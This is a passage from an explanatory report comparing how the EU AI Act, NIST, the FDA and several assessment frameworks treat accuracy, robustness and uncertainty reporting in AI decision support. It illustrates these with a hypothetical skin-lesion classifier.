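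The instructions must describe performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". The Act also lists accuracy for such groups, without that qualification, among the contents of the technical documentation, which regulators can inspect. A regulator might therefore find the 63% figure for the worst-served group in that documentation while the doctor's manual omits it, though it is hard to see how a provider could justify the omission for a medical system.

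Article 13 also requires providers to design systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If the screen shows "malignant, 80%", the deployer needs an explanation of what the 80% means. An honest explanation would include how common melanoma was among the test patients, because the same warning was right far more often in the invented dermatology clinic than in the family practice.

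### Article 14: the person in charge

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and that the provider supply suitable interface tools. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article singles out systems that give people recommendations, which includes all decision support.

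The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A duty concerning awareness of this bias looks hard to enforce, because a provider could print a warning about over-reliance on the first page of the manual and argue that it had done enough.

The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect such a warning to help much. Li and colleagues' participants became only slightly more accurate when they learned that their AI was overconfident. The design of the display may matter more, and Article 14 leaves most of it to the provider.

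### Article 15: accuracy and robustness

The central requirement, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no numerical levels for them.

It treats accidents and attacks separately. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, which, taken literally, is a stricter standard than "appropriate". Backup and fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this, so referring unreadable photographs to a dermatologist could help the mole-reading system meet the standard. The provider's technical measures against deliberate tampering, including adversarial attacks, must suit the circumstances and the risks.

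Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The prediction sets described earlier can create such a loop, because they adjust only to patients who had a biopsy and also influence who gets one.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their terms with those of machine-learning research. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics, but Article 15 doesn't specify which ones to use, so the provider of the mole-reading system could truthfully declare 90% accuracy in the family practice without mentioning that most of the system's warnings there are wrong.

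### Uncertainty about the individual patient

None of the three articles mentions uncertainty, confidence scores or calibration. They require information about how well a system performs in general, but they don't expressly require the system to show how uncertain its answer is for a particular patient. A provider has to explain a confidence score if its system displays one, but doesn't clearly have to add one if the system displays only the word "benign".

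Some systems arguably still need to communicate uncertainty. A doctor can't judge when to override the advice if she sees the same bare answer for lesion B as for a type of mole that the system almost always gets right. A court could conclude that nobody can oversee such a system effectively. But this is an interpretation, and a provider might satisfy the court another way, such as by telling doctors to refer every patient whose skin type was rare in the training photographs.

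### New dates, and some exemptions

Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing their wording. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have taken effect.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices. The mole-reading system belongs to the second group if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as that law generally does for diagnostic software.

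Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a system's type is on the market by the relevant date, it has to comply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies until then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launched the mole-reading system in July 2028 could keep selling it to private practices without ever meeting Article 15. The rule may discourage improvements, since retraining the network on more photographs of dark skin might count as a significant change.

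Medical devices may also get partial exemptions from the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit where product law already offers equal or better protection. The exemptions can cover Articles 13 to 15, so manufacturers can't yet be sure how much of these articles they will have to follow.

Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems, although under the 2026 amendment they needn't guarantee any particular level. A hospital could use AI literacy training to teach doctors what a confidence score means.

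### The missing standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission has requested standards on subjects including accuracy, robustness, transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

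The most relevant standards form a series on trustworthiness, whose parts are at very different stages. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the part on logging went out for comment in May 2026 and is listed for publication in May 2027. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, gives a comment period of 7 August to 7 October 2026 for the part on human oversight. DIN's projects on accuracy and robustness began only on 4 August 2026. These two parts, which should supply the measures for Article 15, therefore appear to be the furthest behind.

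An earlier plan combined accuracy and robustness in one part. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, still refers to that plan in its robustness guide, which offers companies non-binding advice until the European standards are available.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standard on quality management systems for the AI Act as published. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* still marked it as not harmonised when the final vote closed in June 2026, so following it did not yet bring a legal presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard covers how a company organises its work and does not give developers a way to measure robustness.

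To speed up publication, CEN and CENELEC (2025) will skip the final vote on a draft if the response at the comment stage is positive, and will deal with the comments in the next version. The robustness standard could then appear sooner, but with gaps that reviewers had already pointed out.

The logging draft adds to what the law requires. It includes changes in prediction accuracy and data quality among the events that a system can record. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm. For example, a missed melanoma may be discovered only years later, and the hospital could then still look up what the system had recorded about the case.

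The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. In May 2026, it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and others will follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### NIST's framework

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. Its best-known guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023.

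NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Robustness comes under the first, "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the basis for the others. Under the definition NIST uses, a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances", which is more attainable than ISO/IEC's "any circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should limit the harm it causes in unexpected settings. On this view, a mole-classification system that gives no classification for a tattoo is more robust than one that labels it a melanoma.

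NIST includes uncertainty in the framework's measurement tasks, but not among the seven characteristics. It asks for performance tests with "associated measures of uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the test result. If the system classifies 920 of 1,000 lesions correctly, the developer should report 92% accuracy with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. A buyer can use that margin to compare products, but it doesn't help a doctor judge how likely the system is to be wrong about a particular mole.

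Other tasks relate more directly to the individual patient. Organisations should document a system's "knowledge limits" and show that it can fail safely when someone uses it beyond them. To fail safely on lesion B, the mole-reading system would need some way to detect that its training data included few similar photographs. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI also lists confidently stated falsehoods as a risk.

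In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes directly concerns robustness or uncertainty.

### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the mole-reading system is a device and normally needs the FDA's authorisation. A program that suggested diagnoses from a doctor's typed notes might be exempt.

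The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains how software can meet the condition. The 2022 edition recommended telling doctors in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation studies, including any patient groups for whom its performance was untested or highly variable. It also recommended pointing out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, which is closer to a warning about lesion B than anything in Articles 13 to 15.

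The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. The condition about independent review remains, because it is part of the law.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI systems that count as medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers test performance in relevant groups of patients, report the statistical uncertainty of the results and describe known limitations to users. It suggests a "model card", a short summary of how a model was built and how well it works, as one way to present this information. The draft does not generally require a confidence score for each patient.

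### Which texts bind, and whom they reach

| Text | Binding? | Where a reader would see its effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the deployer's instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from the same dates | The interface and the overseer's work |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the same dates | The provider's design and tests |
| European harmonised standards | No, but they make compliance easier to prove | Mostly the provider's processes and records |
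| NIST's framework | No | An organisation's own tests and records |
| FDA guidance | No, but the device law behind it is binding | The application to the FDA, the labelling and sometimes the screen |

In practice, the FDA's guidance has more influence than NIST's framework. The FDA decides whether a device can be sold, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow its recommendations or explain why they haven't.

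### What the maker of the mole-reading system would have to do

The next table applies a plain reading of the AI Act to the invented test results. "The file" means the technical documentation for regulators, which small companies may provide in a simplified form.

| What the maker knows | File | Instructions | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accuracy on its own test set | Yes | Yes | No |
| 84% at a second hospital | Yes | At least the circumstances that lower accuracy | No |
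| 71% on blurred photographs | Yes | At least a warning about blur | No |
| 63% for the worst-served group | Yes | "When appropriate" | No |
| What a score of 80% means | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lesion B is unlike the training photographs | The general limitation | The general limitation | Not expressly |

The maker would have to measure calibration to explain the 80% honestly, although the word "calibration" doesn't appear in the Act. An overall figure could be good even if calibration were poor for dark-skinned patients, so it wouldn't be enough.

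A maker could comply with nearly everything in the table without changing what the screen shows. That would inform family doctors poorly, because they are unlikely to open the manual during a ten-minute appointment. The software could prompt for a new photograph when one is blurred, or display a note when a lesion is unlike those in its training data. The maker would have to test such a note with doctors first.

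### How much is "appropriate"?

The AI Act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy or robustness, so two companies with identical results could reach opposite conclusions. One might accept 71% on blurred photographs because doctors can take another picture, while the other might consider it unsafe because busy doctors won't. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the official request for standards refers to the need for a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose, but that the planned standards do not yet offer that level of detail.

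Defenders of the vague wording can reply that no fixed threshold suits every use. Suppose the law required 90% accuracy of all high-risk systems. In the family practice, software that called every lesion benign would pass easily and miss every cancer. A system that predicts loan defaults might fail even if it were much more accurate than the loan officers it advised.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. Like the similar rule in ISO/IEC's draft, this stops a company from adjusting the thresholds to fit its results, but not from choosing lenient ones at the start.

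The reply is a convincing argument against one threshold for all AI, but a much weaker one against thresholds for a single use. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the right robustness tests depend on the use case, the data and the model, and much is known about all three for software that assesses moles from phone photographs. A dermatology standard could set a minimum sensitivity for such software. The planned accuracy standard won't do this because it isn't specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Portail Qualité lists a future standard on evaluating computer vision systems, which is more relevant but still covers a very wide field.

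Even a dermatology standard couldn't rely on a single number. A system can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every mole, so a standard that sets a minimum sensitivity must also limit false alarms. How many false alarms a health service can tolerate depends partly on how many dermatologists it has, which varies by region.

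## How assessment frameworks score uncertainty and robustness

A hospital that wants to compare diagnostic systems can use an assessment framework, a list of questions or graded levels that covers the qualities expected of a trustworthy system. Frameworks differ in where they place uncertainty, whether users must see it, and what evidence they require for a good result, so the same mole-reading system could do well under one and poorly under another.

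### Five dimensions and four levels

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework developed mainly at Sandia and Los Alamos, two American national laboratories. An expert who knows the AI system scores it for one use, called the target task. Each of five dimensions gets a level from 1 to 4, and level 1 means nobody has addressed that dimension.

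| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Known on at least one similar task | Tested systematically on the target task, with at least one measure of uncertainty | Known in every relevant respect, including the sources of uncertainty; users' own performance measured |
| Bias and robustness | Main sources of bias identified; bias and robustness each measured in at least one respect | Both measured in several respects; users told about known biases and when to use the system | All known respects measured; resulting errors estimated; a process for new concerns |
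| Transparency | Users roughly understand how the system produces its outputs | Users' understanding is approximate but faithful | Users' understanding is accurate, as shown by tests with users |
| Safety and security | Some guardrails; security measures that users can't verify | Stronger guardrails, tested by simulated attacks; only trusted parties see users' data | Even sophisticated misuse prevented; all known threats managed |
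| Usability | Basic interface and some documentation | Interface tested for usability; full training | Interface adapts to the user and keeps improving |

A system must meet every criterion of a level to reach it. (Steinmetz and colleagues write that the score is the "lowest level entirely satisfied", but their examples use the highest.)

Uncertainty comes under performance and first appears at level 3. To choose the dimensions, the researchers combined factors from 12 earlier publications on trust. Three of those included robustness by name, but uncertainty isn't among the factors they list.

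The levels measure how much people know about a system, not how good it is. A system that is right only 60% of the time could reach level 4 for performance if its developers had studied it thoroughly. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore suggest showing the levels alongside the performance results.

Their definition of robustness is much like Freiesleben and Grote's, but the levels don't set a tolerance for lost performance. A system that loses 21 percentage points on blurred photographs can reach the same level as one that loses two.

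From level 3, developers must tell users under which conditions they should and shouldn't use the system. No similar rule requires showing users how uncertain each answer is.

### ChatGPT and an earthquake detector

Steinmetz and colleagues scored two example systems. The first was ChatGPT with GPT-4, a 2023 model, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks whether reports are consistent with nonproliferation agreements. The second was an ensemble of PhaseNet networks used to detect the arrival of earthquake waves in records from ground sensors in Italy.

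| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT had test results for general science but not for nuclear science, and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. The only public set of nuclear questions the researchers found has 100 items, so a score of 80% would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

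PhaseNet reached level 3 for performance because its developers had tested it on Italian data and used the ensemble to estimate uncertainty. Its recall was 0.80 ± 0.05, meaning it found about 80% of the wave arrivals. PhaseNet stayed at level 1 for bias and robustness because the developers had made some measurements of bias but none of robustness. An earlier version of the framework scored bias and robustness separately, which would have given PhaseNet some credit for the bias measurements.

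The two performance scores rely on different kinds of uncertainty. The ±0.05 describes how precisely the researchers know PhaseNet's average performance. ChatGPT lacked an indication of how uncertain each answer was. If the first kind is enough for level 3, the maker of the mole-reading system could reach that level by reporting a margin of error for its average accuracy, even if the doctor's screen showed lesion B only as "benign".

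### Scoring the skin-lesion system

The mole-reading system's target task is to classify lesions in photographs taken by family doctors. Suppose all its test photographs so far have come from hospitals. Each row of the table adds new evidence to the rows above it.

| Evidence added | Performance | Bias and robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the maker's own test set, overall and by skin type | 2 | 1 |
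| Accuracy on blurred photographs | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy and calibration on family doctors' photographs | 3 | 2 |
| Results by skin type, camera and blur for those photographs, with advice to doctors on when not to use the system | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the comparison of skin types measures bias, but nothing measures robustness, so the system is at level 1, like PhaseNet. A single test on blurred photographs would raise it to level 2 whether its accuracy on them was 71% or 31%, because the criterion is only that someone measured robustness.

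Performance reaches level 2 but not level 3 because the earlier results come from a similar task, and there is no test on family doctors' photographs. The distinction is sensible because the system's warnings were much less reliable in the family practice than in the dermatology clinic.

To reach level 3 for bias and robustness, the maker must also tell doctors about the 63% accuracy for the worst-served group. The framework is stricter here than the EU AI Act, which requires such figures in the instructions only "when appropriate".

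Level 4 for performance would require a study of how well doctors decide with the system's help. Without such a study, the scores don't reflect whether doctors notice the warnings or understand the 80% figure.

### The questions in ALTAI

In 2020, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It has questions for an organisation to answer about its own system under each of seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and transparency. The group recommends that the team answering them include data scientists, lawyers and the staff who will use the system.

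Robustness belongs to the second requirement, "technical robustness and safety". Organisations consider whether their data represent the environment in which people will use the system, what attacks it could face, and how they would know it had changed enough to need a new robustness review. They also consider whether the system's own operation could invalidate the assumptions behind its training, as might happen if patients started to avoid a hospital because of its AI.

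The same requirement includes a question about whether the organisation has a procedure for results with low confidence scores. A hospital could answer yes if it sends every lesion scored below 80% confidence to a dermatologist. But this procedure protects patients only if confidence falls when the system becomes less reliable, and it barely fell for Version 2 of the mole-reading system.

Another question is whether the organisation properly communicates the accuracy users can expect. In a footnote, the group explains that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations match actual performance. It also warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some uses, and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives. Over-reliance comes under a different requirement, human agency and oversight, so one team may deal with low-confidence results while another considers how people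 react to them.

ALTAI has no pass mark. According to Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the online version produces recommendations and a chart of how far the system meets each requirement. Both are based on the organisation's own answers. For example, a maker could say that it communicates accuracy because page 40 of the manual states "92%", while a more demanding colleague might answer no.

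### The Fraunhofer catalogue and FUTURE-AI

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents a more technical framework from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, written for both developers and outside assessors. Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* lists the framework's six dimensions as fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Uncertainty estimation is a separate topic within reliability, alongside robustness.

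An assessment begins with the risks of the application. Assessors can set aside a dimension where the risk is low. For the others, the developer sets requirements and shows that the system meets them, using technical tests and documents about its processes.

The maker of the mole-reading system might set a maximum calibration error of 5% on family doctors' photographs and require the system to refer lesions it is uncertain about. An assessor would check the test results and could object that an average calibration error hides the problem for dark-skinned patients. This tests the confidence scores better than ALTAI's question about a procedure does. However, a competitor could set its maximum at 15%, and both products would meet their own requirements.

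FUTURE-AI is a guideline for health care that Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, with 117 experts from 50 countries. Its name stands for six principles, which do not include uncertainty: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

Under robustness, the guideline recommends that developers identify how data vary in practice, train on representative data and test the system against those variations. Testing at other sites comes under universality. The blur test and the second-hospital test on the mole-reading system's report card would therefore count towards different principles, although both measure how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. The guideline's 30 recommendations are more demanding for tools ready for clinical use than for early prototypes, but they do not set a minimum accuracy for a system such as the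 mole reader.

### Benchmark suites

A benchmark suite replaces an assessor's judgement with measurements. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, and robustness by the worst result across altered versions of a question, such as versions with typing errors.

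The separate results showed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. On one test of questions about stories, the third most accurate model was right 72.6% of the time with the original wording and 38.9% with altered versions. The models are now old, but *ConfidenceBench* reports accuracy and calibration separately and shows that newer models also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't capture.

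Benchmarks test the language model rather than the product built on it that a hospital buys. The product may hide the model's confidence, add its own instructions or receive questions unlike those in the benchmark. Steinmetz and colleagues would rate most benchmark results at level 2, for performance on a similar task.

| Framework | Heading for uncertainty | Must users see it for each answer? | What earns a good result |
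|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Calibration Maturity Model | Performance | No | Meeting every criterion of a level |
| ALTAI | Technical robustness and safety | No | The organisation's own answers |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Reliability | Depends on the application | Evidence that the system meets requirements set for its use |
| HELM | Calibration, as a separate measure | No | Test results |

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) groups uncertainty with explainability, because both help clinicians judge an output. This grouping draws attention to how uncertainty is displayed, while a heading such as reliability draws attention to the model. Clinicians need a score that is well calibrated, so that it doesn't mislead them, and displayed where they can see it.

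### Does admitting uncertainty raise trust?

Developers might worry that users will trust a system less if it reports uncertainty. The best-known evidence on this comes from science communication. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. They read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

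People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the decrease came from verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect. This is some reassurance for developers who want to show ranges, but the experiments did not involve AI advice. The readers also had no decision to make and did not see a series of answers in which some turned out to be wrong.

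In decision support, trust should vary from case to case rather than stay steady. An average change of zero in trust could mean that a doctor ignored the uncertainty, or that her trust rose in some cases and fell in others, as it should.

A confidence score adds a promise that the system will indicate when it is likely to be wrong, though it doesn't make the system's diagnoses more accurate. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this promise is a new contract. The system is trustworthy under that contract only if the scores are calibrated and help to separate right answers from wrong ones, including when the system is used in a different clinic.

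Honest uncertainty can therefore make a system more trustworthy while slightly lowering trust in it, and false certainty can do the opposite. Fregosi and colleagues' participants found confident advice more useful, even though the confidence labels were nearly worthless overall. A framework that rewarded systems for raising users' trust would favour labels like these. Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this by aiming for users to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves.

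Dreslin and Baweja (2025) write in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that it remains unclear how analysts in high-stakes work, the intended users of such frameworks, use uncertainty information from AI, or how much it affects their trust and reliance. They planned to show analysts several AI outputs and interview them about what the uncertainty meant to them. Interviews can reveal misunderstandings, but measuring reliance would require cases with known answers.

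### Good documents, unchanged decisions

Critics often object that checklists reward paperwork. The maker of the mole-reading system could write a complete manual, train its staff and record every test, and doctors might still send home as many patients with melanoma as before.

Steinmetz and colleagues partly address this by requiring results from users at level 4 for performance and tests of users' understanding at level 4 for transparency. But they say level 4 may be aspirational for many current systems. Buyers will therefore mostly compare systems at levels 1 to 3, which don't require measuring whether users make better decisions. A hospital could ask for a study of this without requiring the rest of level 4.

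The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes ALTAI more modestly, as a way to encourage reflection, and says that a completed assessment does not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements. This is a fair defence of the list as an internal exercise, but it doesn't justify using the resulting chart in an advertisement.

A developer has a reason to judge its own system generously, and outside assessors would remove that conflict of interest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an assessment process for people who had no part in designing, developing or deploying the system. The process ends with a report that recommends improvements. The paper reports applying it to a company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing resources, and interviewing experts about the process.

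However, outsiders can only assess what they are allowed to see. A hospital that buys a finished product often doesn't get detailed information about the training data or the tests. It could still test the product on a few hundred local photographs with known diagnoses and compare the results with the maker's claims.

### When a good average hides a bad score

Suppose one mole-reading system is at level 3 on four dimensions and level 1 on the fifth, bias and robustness, because nobody has measured how it copes with blur or a new camera. A second system is at level 3 on three dimensions and level 2 on the other two. Both average 2.6. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that the first system's robustness is unknown.

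Steinmetz and colleagues report all five levels rather than an average. Within each dimension, a single unmet criterion holds the level down, so a strength can't cancel a weakness. ChatGPT could explain its answers when asked, but it stayed at level 1 for transparency because its weights were private. This method hides progress, as with PhaseNet's bias measurements, so the researchers note which higher-level criteria a system already meets.

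The Fraunhofer catalogue also has assessors judge each dimension separately before they consider the system as a whole. The final step is useful because the dimensions can conflict. For instance, referring more lesions to a dermatologist could improve reliability but make the system less useful to a practice with a six-month waiting list.

With separate scores, the hospital must still decide which weaknesses would rule a product out. A practice could set minimum levels before it sees any offers, such as level 3 for performance and for bias and robustness, and then compare only the products that meet them. Since the levels measure knowledge, the practice would also need to set minimum results, such as a sensitivity of 95% for each skin type.

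### When assessors disagree

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are partly subjective, because they designed them to suit many kinds of AI. For example, they put PhaseNet at level 1 for usability because people need programming skills to use it, but add that it could reach level 2 through an existing set of tools called SeisBench. The score depends on whether the assessor counts those tools as part of the system.

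ChatGPT's level 2 for bias and robustness is also questionable. The researchers cite earlier studies of its bias and robustness, but the evidence they list in their scoring chart is that it warns users and ranked seventh in LMSYS arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. That rank does not measure how well ChatGPT's accuracy holds up when conditions change. Another assessor might have given ChatGPT level 1, or accepted the earlier studies as enough for level 2.

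Disagreement is easy to measure. Suppose two experts independently score 20 systems for performance and give the same level to 14 of them, or 70%. Each expert puts 12 systems at level 2, four at level 1 and four at level 3. By chance alone, they would agree on

$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 44\%$$

of the systems. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

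$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.46.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.46, two products could easily score one level apart just because different people scored them.

Steinmetz and colleagues do not report testing whether two experts would reach the same scores. They say that the framework has been "tremendously useful" in conversations about trust, which is evidence that it helps people talk but not that their scores would agree. They present the levels mainly as a way to structure such conversations. Some disagreement may even be productive there, but it matters much more if a hospital writes "level 3" into a contract.

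The evidence for the other frameworks is mostly of the same kind. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot of an earlier version of ALTAI, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI also drew on 50 in-depth interviews with companies. FUTURE-AI is based on agreement among experts. Feedback and expert agreement can make questions clearer and fill gaps, but they can't show that systems with better scores lead to better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to score several systems, then measure how often their users follow right advice and reject wrong advice.
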